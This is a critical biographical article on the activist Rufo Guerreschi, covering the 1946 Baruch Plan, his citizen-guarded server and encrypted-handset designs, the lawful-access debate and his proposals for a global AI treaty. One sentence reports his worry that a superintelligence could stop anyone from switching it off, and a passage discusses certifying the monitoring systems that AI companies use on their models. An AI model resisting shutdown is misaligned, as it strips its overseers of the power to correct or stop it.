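# Rufo Guerreschi: from digital rights entrepreneur to campaigner for a global AI treaty

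## Early career: world democracy, mobile software and online participation, 2000 to 2012

Rufo Guerreschi is an Italian activist and entrepreneur who campaigns for an international treaty on artificial intelligence. He is president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an alliance of non-governmental organisations he convened in July 2024. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls for a treaty led by the United States and China to prevent Superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks) and grave misuse of AI, and to reduce the global concentration of power and wealth. Before taking up AI, he spent about twenty years working on world democracy, mobile software, online participation and computer security.

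### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The Coalition takes its name from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. A US government committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, worked out what the United States should propose to it. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in recommending an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. The board left out enforcement because mentioning penalties would have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old who had advised presidents since the First World War, as lead negotiator, and Baruch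 added enforcement to the proposal.

He presented the plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium and thorium in the ground. National governments and their citizens could run research reactors and do other less dangerous work under its licence. Only the authority could study atomic explosives, which would teach its staff enough to recognise misuse.

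This monopoly was also meant to make inspection easier. Under a simple ban on bombs, inspectors would have to work out the true purpose of each national plant. If only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, finding anyone else running one would prove a violation.

Baruch wanted punishment to be immediate and certain, but under the UN Charter any of the five great powers could block it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission. He feared that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate in the Security Council could take up the time left to respond. He proposed removing the veto only in matters of atomic weapons. The plan would come into force in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of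 its stock only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: first a convention banning nuclear weapons, then measures to check that states obeyed it. He also refused any weakening of the veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could verify that others had none. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. As the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, the majority meant little because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had failed.

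Historians still argue over how much Baruch's terms mattered. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal version and rejected Baruch's at once. Oppenheimer thought the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In November 1946 he approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. On this evidence, softer terms would probably have failed too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which eventually emerged in 1957, regulates and oversees nuclear activity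 but has none of the ownership powers Baruch wanted.

### World citizenship and a year in mobile software

Most of the record of Guerreschi's career comes from Guerreschi himself, chiefly through the web pages of the Trustless Computing Association, a non-profit he founded later. Outside sources confirm that several of his employers and organisations existed, but contain much less about what he did there.

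Guerreschi dates his activism to 2000, when he met Troy Davis of the World Citizen Foundation in New York. Troy's father, Garry Davis, a peace campaigner known as "World citizen number one", had interrupted the UN General Assembly in Paris in November 1948 to call for a global constituent assembly, a meeting of delegates who would write the founding charter of a new political body. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey*, Guerreschi spent six months as Troy Davis's deputy director, looking for money and methods to run such a process over the internet. He told much the same story several years later to the Rome blogger Roberto Galoppini, whose *Italian Open Source Evangelists* quotes him as saying that he discovered free software (software that anyone may read, change and share) in early 2001, while drafting the foundation's grant proposals. The proposals were for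 software that would let citizens organise and control a global constituent process themselves. He mentions no finished program from those months, but he writes that nearly all his work since has aimed at bringing about a global constituent assembly.

In 2001 he attended the first World Social Forum, a gathering of political and social movements from many countries, in Porto Alegre, Brazil. He went for the World Citizen Foundation and as a delegate of the Public Sphere Project, a Seattle-based programme of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. He recalls leaving convinced that the internet could let activists steer and fund transnational movements democratically.

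He then spent a year with 4thpass, a Seattle company whose software let mobile operators sell applications to their customers, years before the iPhone. According to Peretz's trade-press report *Motorola Snags 4thpass*, an operator ran a download server that matched each Java application to the handsets able to run it and delivered it over the air. The same system validated applications, controlled how they behaved on the phone and the network, and gave the operator several ways to bill for them. Telefónica Móviles in Spain, LG Telecom in Korea and Nextel were already using it. Motorola invested in 4thpass in 2001 and bought it in 2002. Techdirt's *Motorola Buys Into Java* (2002) reported the purchase on 16 September, and RCR Wireless later gave the same year.

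Guerreschi's biography on the Trustless Computing Association website says that as Global Vice President of 4thpass he "pioneered the first Java mobile app store system" and secured more than €10 million in deals with clients such as Telefónica. Trade press reports confirm the product, the sale to Motorola and Telefónica's role as a customer. Peretz does not mention Guerreschi or call the system the first of its kind, so the job title and the €10 million rest on Guerreschi's word. In his other, longer account, he describes his time there more modestly, saying he went to 4thpass for a year "to acquire skills".

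### Software for parties, and the problem of the server

Back in activism, Guerreschi founded a non-profit in 2003 called Sammondano, an Esperanto name he translates as people who share the same world. He says its mission was to democratise global institutions and the media with the help of the internet, but he does not describe any product or campaign. By his account, every organisation he founded afterwards adopted its goals.

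Participatory Technologies, the company he started in 2004 and ran as chief executive, made open-source platforms on which members of a political organisation could take part in its decisions online. He writes that it worked on three continents and with European parties that were then considering EU-wide membership. He names none of the clients, so it is hard to judge how many people used the software or what they decided with it. Galoppini provides some outside support for the timing. He recalls that Guerreschi asked him for advice on free software licences about four years before their interview, roughly when the company began.

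In 2007 he moved on to the Telematics Freedom Foundation. "Telematics" is an older word for services that combine computing and telecommunications. The P2P Foundation's *Telematics Freedom Foundation* reproduces the organization's statement of purpose, which was to bring the freedoms that free software had given personal computer users to the web and mobile phones. The organization wanted people to have full control over the online services they used.

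Someone who installs free software on a PC can read the source code, build the program from it and know what the machine is running. The usual free software licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code too. This requirement does not apply to a company that runs a program on its own server and lets people use it through a browser, because the company never distributes the program. The Affero version of the licence closes this gap by requiring the operator of a web service who modifies a program under this licence to let the service's users download the modified source code.

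But users still can't tell whether the server runs the same code they download. Suppose a party picks its candidates on a web platform, and a member checks the source code and finds that it counts votes correctly. The operator may be running a copy with a few extra lines that change some votes or record who voted for whom, and the member would see the same page. To rule this out, somebody has to examine the server itself and make sure that nobody alters it afterwards.

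Guerreschi's answer was the CivicRoom, a server room that no one, including administrators, could enter unless five ordinary citizens were present. The citizens acted somewhat like a jury and were accountable to a non-profit. He took the idea from paper elections, with the server in place of the ballot box. Voters can't follow their ballots after dropping them into the box, and have no particular reason to trust the officials who handle them. People with opposed interests protect the count by watching the box the whole time, so fraud would require rivals to collude. Similarly, if witnesses see the published software installed on the stated hardware, and no one can touch that hardware later without witnesses, users have grounds to believe that the server is running the same software they downloaded.

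Those grounds are fairly good against an administrator who would walk in and swap a disk. A locked door doesn't stop one who logs in over the network, so the operator would also have to shut off or record remote access. Five citizens picked at random can see that a technician has replaced a part, but few of them could judge what the new part does, and they would not notice a chip that someone had tampered with at the factory. Guerreschi later accepted much of this. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013, he wrote that free software and a sound procedure for servers were "not nearly enough to provide meaningful freedom". In the same year he extended the CivicRoom into a larger design that included handsets and court-ordered interception.

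He also cites two later events in support of the idea. After Snowden's leaks, the director of the US National Security Agency proposed a "two-man rule" for server rooms. And by Guerreschi's account, the security expert Bruce Schneier gave a talk recommending in-person "secret sharing", which splits a key among several people who must come together to use it. Both support the principle that no one should have sole access. But the NSA's rule pairs one insider with another, so it can't reassure an outsider who distrusts the whole agency, which is what the CivicRoom was meant to do.

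His pages give different years for when he had the idea. The Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey* says he first conceived it in 2008, but its next paragraph traces it to a 2007 blog post. He gives 2007 again in the association's post *Here comes User Verified Social Telematics 2.0!* (2013), where he credits the concept to the Telematics Freedom Foundation. The earlier year is more likely, since he also dates the first public demonstration to 2007.

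For that demonstration he put up a physical installation beside the Ara Pacis, an ancient altar in the centre of Rome, during what he calls a major technology event. This may have been the Innovation Festival of 6 to 10 June 2007. Galoppini (2007), in *Open Source Events*, announced that LAit, a technology body for the Lazio region, was organising the festival, that the free software pioneers Richard Stallman and Bruce Perens would attend, and that the Ara Pacis auditorium would host an evening on free software on 8 June. Only the matching place and year connect the two. An installation can show visitors how the procedure works, but not whether citizens would turn up at short notice month after month, or whether an operator with a broken server at three in the morning would wait for them. Guerreschi describes no service from those years that ran behind such a door.

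The foundation's statute also guarded against its founder keeping control. Once its online participation platform had 10,000 users, the entire governance of the foundation had to pass to them. Founders of democratic projects often promise to hand over power later, and a fixed threshold makes the handover harder to postpone. But someone has to count the users and remove fake accounts, and until the handover that person works for the founder. The rule seems never to have been tested, as Guerreschi's history of the foundation mentions no transfer of control.

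There is little independent record of the foundation's work. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, has a stub that credits the foundation with tools for "continuous democracy", in which citizens have a say between elections as well as at them. The stub also lists a universal audiovisual library and "social video packs" for participatory journalism. Its sections on membership, funding and lessons learned are empty.

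The last of his ventures from this period, Open Media Park, was a planned technology park in Rome for cybersecurity and new media. Guerreschi was its chief executive, and he writes that its valuation rose from €3 million to €21 million under him. He gives no dates and does not say who valued the project or how. Even if the figures are right, they are estimates of the project's worth and don't mean that anyone invested €21 million or that the park opened.

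## The Trustless Computing Association: design, certification and a start-up, 2013 to 2023

Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 persuaded Guerreschi that a guarded server room protected only one of the many points where a system could be compromised. In the history he wrote for the Trustless Computing Association, he recalls learning that all IT was insecure from the start, down to the processor, the random number generator, the chip factory and the bodies that set security standards. An encryption app, for example, scrambles a message so that nobody can read it in transit, but the phone has to hold the readable text while its owner types. Malicious code in the operating system or the processor can copy the text then, and inspecting the app's source code will not reveal it.

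Guerreschi came to call his remedy trustless computing, meaning IT whose users don't have to trust any person, company or supplier because independent people can check every critical step. Chip fabrication is probably the hardest step to check. At a session he moderated in Geneva, he quoted the US Defense Science Board's 2005 conclusion that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", according to an outside report, Digital Watch's *Building the trustless computing certification body* (2019).

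### The 2013 design

In September 2013 Guerreschi published a design called User Verified Social Telematics on what is now the Trustless Computing Association's website. The design added a second device, the CivicPod, to an unmodified smartphone. The CivicPod was a touch-screen handset three millimetres thick, with its own encryption hardware. It sat in a hard case on the back of the phone and connected to it by Bluetooth. In his storyboard, a man answers a call on his ordinary phone and hears only noise. He realises the call is private, switches on the CivicPod and hears his friend.

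The CivicPod would also have worked as a television remote control, with two cameras tracking the user's fingers to allow typing on the TV screen. Every such feature adds code for experts to check, making the device harder to verify. Guerreschi estimated that a CivicPod and its TV attachment would cost €80 to €120 if a maker produced more than 50,000, and customers would pay this off through a monthly fee of €12 to €16.

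Staff would assemble and test the handsets in public view, in a street-facing shop called a CivicLab. A buyer would show two identity papers in front of two witnesses, set passwords in something like a voting booth, and pay cash. A committee of digital rights organisations would regularly certify each shop's operator. Public assembly makes it hard to tamper with a handset between the workbench and the customer, but it does not protect chips made elsewhere. Guerreschi wanted similar procedures for making some components, and later proposed citizen witnesses in the chip factory.

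The CivicRoom, the citizen-guarded server room from his earlier work, stood in a corner of the shop. It now measured three metres by four and had seven locks on the door. Cameras would stream what happened inside to the web, except where this would expose personal data or a lawful interception. He also planned to severely limit remote access, which the earlier version had left open. Anyone entering needed a jury of five to ten people, chosen at random or because their interests conflicted.

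Each juror had two codes, an access code and an emergency code. Suppose that agents without a valid order try to force five jurors to open the door. If two jurors type their emergency codes, the system alerts all users and a full review begins. If three do, a majority, the system destroys all the data. Nobody can find out who typed which code, so the agents don't know whom to punish. Guerreschi also meant jurors to use the emergency codes against entries that were legal but unconstitutional, as a form of civil disobedience.

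This lets three strangers wipe out a service. If one volunteer in five would use the emergency code on any police visit, and jurors decide independently, a jury of five would trigger at least the alert on about 26% of visits. It would destroy everything on about 6%. Over twelve visits, the chance of losing the data at least once is about one half. If only one volunteer in ten would use the code, that chance falls to about one in ten. The operator would also lose records that telecommunications law requires it to keep.

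A court order would take this route:

1. Each encrypted call carries a number that identifies the provider, so the court knows which CivicLab holds the suspect's keys and sends an officer there.
2. Staff check the officer's papers and telephone the court. The authorisation covers one user's keys but does not name the user.
3. Five volunteers, drawn at random from the lab's users or local residents, come and prove their identity. They receive a few tens of euros, and the list of volunteers changes every three months.
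4. Once the room is open, a console switches on. The officer enters one user's identifier and has a single chance to download that user's keys to a USB drive.
5. The console encrypts the keys so that only the officer can read them, which makes the drive useless to a thief.
6. The console locks, and only a fresh opening of the room will start it again.

Outside the room, the police use one key to read the user's logs and another to decrypt calls and messages. The interception key expires after a month.

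The jurors can see that one officer came and made one download, but they can't judge whether the order is justified because they never learn whom it concerns. They are supposed to use the emergency codes to block unconstitutional access, yet they have almost no information on which to base that decision. If two jurors raise the alarm, the alert goes to everyone, including the suspect.

Guerreschi later gave the jury a larger role. In the Trustless Computing Association's *From Crypto AG to digital democracy and peace*, he writes that investigators in a national case would have to convince five randomly chosen citizens. In a 2022 interview with the Geneva newspaper Le Temps, *We need to reconcile civic freedom with legitimate access to data*, he again proposes a jury, this time to decide whether governments' requests are legitimate and legal. But jurors have to see the evidence to weigh it,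 so five citizens may learn who the suspect is.

### The dispute over lawful access

The CivicRoom held users' keys because interception law would apply to commercial operators as it does to telephone companies. For groups exempt from that law, Guerreschi planned a version that kept the keys on users' devices.

Many cryptographers think nobody should build such a store of keys. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) is the standard statement of the case. The fifteen people who wrote it include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of public-key encryption, and Bruce Schneier, whom Guerreschi cites in support of the CivicRoom. They argue that a thief who steals the police's keys can read whatever the police can read. Well-designed messaging software limits the damage from a theft through "forward secrecy". It makes a new key for each exchange and deletes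 it afterwards, so someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. An operator that has to give the police access must keep those keys. With the usual modern form of encryption, whoever holds the key can also forge messages.

Abelson and colleagues back this up with cases. In 2004 and 2005 unknown people used the wiretapping functions of a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. At Telecom Italia, insiders apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over ten years. In *The ongoing crypto wars*, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel has since added the example of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that reached American telephone companies' wiretap systems.

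Another worry is that if one government obtains access, others will demand it, and somebody must decide which of them respect the law enough to have it. Abelson and colleagues ask whether a British developer whose app has users in China would have to give the Chinese police access.

In the Trustless Computing Association's *From the German Interior and FBI-NY lawful access proposals*, a post from 2018, Guerreschi agrees with the experts that any foreseeable scheme that governments imposed on all IT would create unacceptable risks. But he points out that they had studied compulsory schemes for ordinary products, whereas his was voluntary and covered only systems built to far higher standards. He offers lawful access because, he argues, security agencies can already hack almost every device, and they sabotage chips and standards to keep it that way. Criminals would flock to a phone that the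 agencies couldn't hack, and the agencies would try to sabotage it. They would have less reason to do so if they had a reliable legal way in.

He sums this up as "both or neither" in the Trustless Computing Association's *Calls for lawful access mechanisms, the need for much better IT security* (2020). A careful procedure for releasing keys is pointless if the phone is easy to hack, and in his view a phone that is hard to hack needs the same witnesses and inspections as the procedure. In the association's *If backdoors are already everywhere*, written in 2016 during Apple's dispute with the FBI, he cites a working precedent at SERPRO, Brazil's state IT agency, where four officials from different public bodies must be present before anyone can open a state employee's email under a court order. He adds that privacy activists had often ostracised him for such ideas.

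The jury is a fairly good safeguard against dishonest insiders. The insiders at Telecom Italia could hardly have had thousands of people wiretapped in secret if every use of the keys had required five outsiders to be present. Abelson and colleagues themselves write that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them between several holders. They reject this for police access because the police want data quickly. Guerreschi gives up the speed, which solves the engineering problem only if the police accept the delay.

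His answer offers less protection against an intruder who doesn't need to enter the room. In the Greek case, the unknown intruders activated functions already present in Vodafone's switch, and witnesses at a door might have noticed nothing. A single flaw in the CivicRoom's software or chips could expose every user's keys at once. The monthly expiry of keys limits what the police can do with one release, but falls well short of forward secrecy. The precedent also remains, since a government that knows the keys exist can change the law and demand them without a jury. Criminals can avoid a voluntary service, so the police would gain little beyond the assurance that it had not become a haven.

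### Conferences and a certification body

The association's *About Us* page dates its founding to 2015, while the 2018 post and the association's profile on an events site date it to 2014. Guerreschi signed the 2013 design as executive director of the Open Media Cluster, which the association's *Main Publications and Research Documents* lists as its name before 2018.

The association's best-documented work is a conference series, Free and Safe in Cyberspace. EIT Digital, a European innovation organisation, ran the first edition with Guerreschi in Brussels on 24 and 25 September 2015. The speakers included Schneier, Preneel, Richard Stallman and Michael Sieber of the European Defence Agency. *Panel at Free and Safe in Cyberspace 2015* (2015), on Schneier's website, confirms that Guerreschi moderated a panel with all four. The cryptographers Yvo Desmedt and Jovan Golic presented ways to split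 keys between independent offline parties while keeping forward secrecy, which would fix a weakness in the 2013 design. Golic, who worked for EIT Digital, said he wanted security, privacy and lawful surveillance together, and later became an adviser to the association.

Other speakers did not necessarily agree. Schneier had co-authored *Keys under doormats* only months before, and Preneel still teaches its argument. Editions followed in Iguazu, New York, Berlin, Geneva and Zurich. Guerreschi counts eleven editions by spring 2023, with more than 120 participants.

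He also assembled partners for a complete supply chain, including Kryptus, a Brazilian maker of processors with an inspectable design; the German operating-system firm Kernkonzept; and the German AI research centre DFKI. Kernkonzept's chief executive spoke in Brussels about isolating untrusted components to make verification simpler. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Traction with nation states*, the Austrian and Italian bodies that certify IT for state secrets were formal partners in its bids for EU research money in 2015 and 2016. Guerreschi says proposals were submitted but does not mention winning a grant. The association moved its offices to Berlin in May 2018, then to Switzerland after a Geneva accelerator accepted its start-up that September.

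The partners were meant to supply products for the Trustless Computing Certification Body, which would set standards and check devices, factories, server rooms and the release of keys. In their 2018 position paper, *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, Guerreschi and Dhawan argue that such a body could certify systems much more secure than the best civilian and military ones while allowing only legitimate access. The first certified system would be Seevik Net, a network of slim handsets and shared servers for diplomats, officials and, later, ordinary citizens. The CivicRoom became the Seevik Room.

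Guerreschi launched both in preliminary form at the eighth conference, in Geneva and online, in June 2021. In October 2024, the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body* still described the body as a proposal. The association was looking for founding states to pay an average of CHF 2 million each. The body would hold any application from the United States, China or Israel until all three had applied. This rule stops one of them from dominating the body, but it also lets any one keep the other two out. Guerreschi reports interest from nine states in one place and contact with more than fifteen in another, but names none that joined. By his account, governments were reluctant to admit how insecure their own communications were, and in March 2023 he turned towards control systems for AI.

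### TRUSTLESS.AI

The start-up, TRUSTLESS.AI, was meant to build the first handset and sell it to people wealthy enough to pay for security. It joined the Fintech Fusion accelerator in Geneva in September 2018 and worked with three family offices, firms that manage the money of wealthy families. In 2020 Guerreschi reported in *Unimagined Freedom and Peace of Mind for your Private Digital Life*, a pitch to investors and private banks, that the company had raised CHF 130,000, on top of CHF 300,000 from the founders and team. He wanted another CHF 6.5 million in two rounds. He planned for banks to offer the two-millimetre Seevik Pod to clients for CHF 500 to 3,000 a year, with 10,000 on sale by September 2022 and two million pods or phones a year later.

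The company made a proof of concept that, according to its own profile on Startup.Network, "simulates in high fidelity" what the product would be like to hold and use. Such a device can help win customers, but it does not show whether the product would resist an attack. The company had also built an early engineering model, which it was revising around a new processor and operating system. It had no certified device, and there was no working body to certify one.

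The certification body was to own the start-up, so that a democratic institution, rather than private investors, would control the technology. But it would then have been judging its own company's product, and rival makers would have had reason to doubt its verdicts.

MACH37, an American cybersecurity accelerator, chose the company in late 2021 and acquired a right to 3% of its shares. Guerreschi reports dozens of meetings with state-backed investment funds, but no investment from them. The company directory Motherbase dates the closure to October 2023, while Guerreschi puts it in September. His roadmap had planned for two million devices to be on sale that September.

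## The turn to AI governance and the founding of the Coalition, 2023 to early 2025

By the time TRUSTLESS.AI closed, Guerreschi had moved on to AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, leading scientists and company heads began asking for new international bodies, and he saw a chance for the kind of global institution he had wanted since 2000. On 28 June 2023 he presented the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative at a public UN event of the Community of Democracies, an association of states. He has also dated the Initiative to March 2023, which is probably when he began work on it.

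In the founding text, the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk*, Guerreschi described two dangers. A few firms and states could use AI to manipulate elections and entrench their power, and developers could lose control of a superintelligence, which might then stop anyone from switching it off. He expected the EU's AI Act, then in draft, to protect democracy about as poorly as earlier laws had protected it from social media.

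Experts worried about losing control of AI were proposing an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guerreschi thought that agency a good starting point, but too weak and too exclusive. Twelve self-selected countries had negotiated its statute between 1955 and 1957, and several states had built bombs despite it. He also thought it lacked the independence to settle accusations, and claimed that the United States had convinced the Security Council in 2003 that Iraq had nuclear weapons. In fact, the agency's inspectors told the Council they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded without the Council's authorisation. His example therefore shows an agency that was right but could not restrain a great power, a difficulty his own proposal shares.

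### The three bodies

Guerreschi proposed a safety agency, a public-benefit AI laboratory and an IT security agency. In 2023 he described them as separate organisations under a common framework, but by 2024 he described them as parts of a single organisation.

The safety agency would set worldwide standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI. It would coordinate the intelligence services and police of member states, monitor large data centres, and subject AI researchers to the kind of scrutiny that nuclear and bioweapons scientists already face. He suggested that a state or firm that defied the ban could face severe embargoes or even joint military strikes on its facilities.

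The laboratory would build the most capable AI that humans can still control. In 2023 he defined this as AI with less than a one-in-a-million risk of causing extinction or a severe catastrophe over the next hundred years. Nobody knows how to measure a risk that small for an AI system. He later loosened this standard in the Trustless Computing Association's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, an entry for a competition run by a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Under that proposal, the new organisation would set and regularly update its own definition of "safe", which he accepted would be arbitrary.

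Under his early plans, the laboratory might sit in a neutral country or on a nuclear-powered ship that moved between ports. It would pay staff double the market rate, while member states would make it a crime to work abroad on dangerous AI and might conscript their experts. His 2024 plan, set out in the Trustless Computing Association's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, offers market pay and brings in private AI companies, which would contribute staff and intellectual property for a share of the revenue. The first seven states and companies to join would get temporary economic and voting advantages, whereas in 2023 he had promised all states equal terms.

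Guerreschi estimated that the laboratory would initially cost at least $15 billion, and he expected the cost to grow five- to tenfold each year unless more efficient designs appeared. At that rate it would need $75 billion to $150 billion in its second year and $375 billion to $1.5 trillion in its third. Investors were to provide most of the money, relying on the laboratory's future income and on advance orders from member states. In March 2024 he consulted the UN missions of four African and South American states, whose sovereign wealth funds held $130 billion between them, enough for the first year and perhaps the second but not the third.

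The laboratory might also build what it was meant to prevent. Guerreschi allows that the organisation might relax its limits or "even intentionally unleash a Superintelligence" if safety research advanced or a rival were about to release something more dangerous. Baruch's authority would also have had a monopoly on studying atomic explosives, but it needed this knowledge to recognise misuse. States outside Guerreschi's organisation would have good reason to continue their own programmes if its laboratory might one day release a Superintelligence.

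He proposed reusing his earlier certification body as the IT security agency. In the Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), he writes that the agency "will be" the Trustless Computing Certification Body and Seevik Net. He also kept the slim handset, carried in a leather wallet or on the back of a smartphone, and lawful access through in-person procedures. He estimated that the system would take less than two years and cost under CHF 100 million, although his start-up was then nearing its end without a finished device.

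AI gave the old plan a new use. The agency would certify the systems that AI companies use to control their models, such as the software that installs updates, monitors the model and flags illegal use. Certification could give a treaty inspector reason to believe that nobody had secretly altered the monitoring. It would not make the model safe, because an unaltered monitor can still miss dangerous behaviour. The handsets also posed a timing problem, because Guerreschi wanted diplomats to use them while negotiating the creation of the organisation that was supposed to certify them.

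### A constituent assembly for AI

Guerreschi acknowledged that a body with these powers might turn into a global dictatorship or oligarchy, or provoke a nuclear war with a state that opposed it. His main safeguard was the process of founding it, because the founders' mistakes might be impossible to correct later. He cited OpenAI as a warning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that control of the company should eventually pass to all of humanity, but he had only one of seven votes on the board that would decide. Guerreschi wanted democratic control from the beginning, and a new constituent assembly every ten years or so to revise the charter.

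Guerreschi published his call for an "Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications" on 18 October 2023, according to the Trustless Computing Association's timeline. He again took encouragement from Altman, who he said had described the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 as a "platonic ideal" for governing AI.

He made the historical case most fully in a speech of 12 June 2024, *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024). He argued that the Baruch Plan failed because it needed the approval of every veto-holding power from the outset, when their approval should be "the end goal and not the starting-point of a process". He considered the founding of the United States a better precedent. In 1786 five states met at Annapolis and called for a larger convention, which met in Philadelphia the next year and wrote a federal constitution. The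 constitution came into force once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, and the other four ratified it later.

From the keynote and the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, his version for AI would run as follows:

1. NGOs and experts persuade about seven states from different parts of the world to meet in Geneva.
2. Those states agree on the assembly's mandate and on the rules for electing it.
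3. They invite every other state. The United States and China may apply at any time, but neither becomes a full participant until the other joins.
4. The assembly drafts a treaty, deciding by majority or supermajority. Population and GDP determine the weight of each state's vote. Citizens elect 20% of the delegates directly, and a random draw picks another 5%.
5. The new organisation later asks the UN General Assembly for a place in the UN system, while keeping control of its own affairs.

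Guerreschi justified counting GDP by pointing out that three billion people are illiterate or offline. The treaty would oblige members to fix this by a set date, and the weight of GDP would fall to zero as they did. If population and GDP counted equally at first, the United States' share of the states' votes in a full assembly would fall from about 15% to 4%, because it has about 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its GDP. China has about 17% of each, so its share would stay at about 17%. Guerreschi says he is ready to offer the AI superpowers substantially more weight, and the United States would probably insist that this be permanent.

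The history of the Baruch Plan gives his diagnosis little support. The plan won a majority, but the majority could not make the Soviet Union comply. Even if a constituent assembly had approved the same text without the Soviet Union, Stalin would have kept building his bomb.

The American analogy is weak too. The thirteen states shared a language, had just fought a war together and already sent delegates to a common Congress, which endorsed the Philadelphia convention before it met. The convention was strengthening an existing union, whereas Guerreschi's seven states would be starting one, and he wanted them to be as different from each other as possible. The American states did hold widely opposing political and religious views, as he stresses, but they had common institutions in which to argue about them.

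Nine states could not bind the other four either, because the Constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island boycotted the convention and held out until 1790, when it joined under threat of a trade embargo. The threat worked because the union was far larger than Rhode Island. In Guerreschi's plan, the holdouts would be the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, and seven smaller states could do little to make them stop.

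He answers in the Trustless Computing Association's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* that other states would join before the superpowers do, because the laboratory would give them advanced AI of their own and a stronger position in later negotiations. He concedes that the safety goals need both superpowers. He also cites the International Criminal Court. Trinidad and Tobago helped to start it, and the World Federalist Movement, an NGO that campaigns for democratic world institutions, coordinated a coalition of 1,600 NGOs for it. The court is a better precedent than Philadelphia because it shows that small states and campaigners can bring about a modern treaty. But the United States, China and Russia have all stayed outside it.

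The plan is stronger where it involves the supply of chips. In the Trustless Computing Association's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, Guerreschi suggests that Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany join early, because frontier AI depends on their industries. Together they could put pressure on the superpowers by threatening to withhold supplies. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its security, and the other two are American allies, so all three would be hard to recruit unless the United States had already joined.

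The United States and China can join only together, a rule he adapted from his certification body. It has the same drawback here, because either country could block the other's membership by staying away, even though the method was meant to avoid the veto.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of Superintelligence, propose starting instead with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. This puts the hardest negotiation first. If the two governments refuse, there is no agreement, whereas Guerreschi could still have a small club with a laboratory, though it would not stop the AI race.

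### The search for seven states

The summit meant to open this process was repeatedly postponed. In June 2023 Guerreschi wanted a few pioneering nations to convene it in Geneva that autumn. By October he had set 20 and 21 March 2024 for a conference of his own. In November he was looking for donors to a $1.5 million proposal, as he wrote in *Why a handful of nations shaping the global governance of AI* (2023). The date then moved to 12 and 13 June 2024. In *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, Guerreschi wrote that he was close to gathering the five to seven states he needed.

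About two weeks later, in April 2024, he admitted defeat. He reported in the Trustless Computing Association's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that seven states and three of the five leading American AI companies had shown some interest, but only one small state, which he does not name, had agreed to take part. He was the only full-time worker, and he was unpaid. The gap between interest and participation suggests that his other reports of progress from that spring, such as a letter of interest from a regional organisation with dozens of members, are also weak evidence of commitment, since diplomats can easily express interest.

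He soon resumed. On 23 April he opened a public appeal, the Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), moved the Geneva summit to November, and turned the June date into a two-hour "pre-summit". It took place on 12 June at a country estate in Manduria, in southern Italy, which was also the venue of a side event to that week's G7 summit. The Millennium Project's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024), a notice from a futures research group whose director was one of the speakers, confirms the plans for the event. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit was held along the G7 Summit in Italy* lists the other speakers, including Muhammadou Kah, The Gambia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Brando Benifei, who had co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, and Patrick Roberts of the RAND Corporation, an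 American research institute. They debated whether a constituent assembly would be a better way to make an AI treaty, but no group of states was there to begin such an assembly.

The November summit almost certainly did not happen. After the Coalition's launch in December, Guerreschi applied for money for the *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. In the application, he still planned to hold the "1st" summit in spring 2025. He also credited himself with eleven earlier conferences. That was the same number as in spring 2023, so the twelfth, which he had planned alongside the Geneva summit, had probably not taken place either.

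### The Coalition

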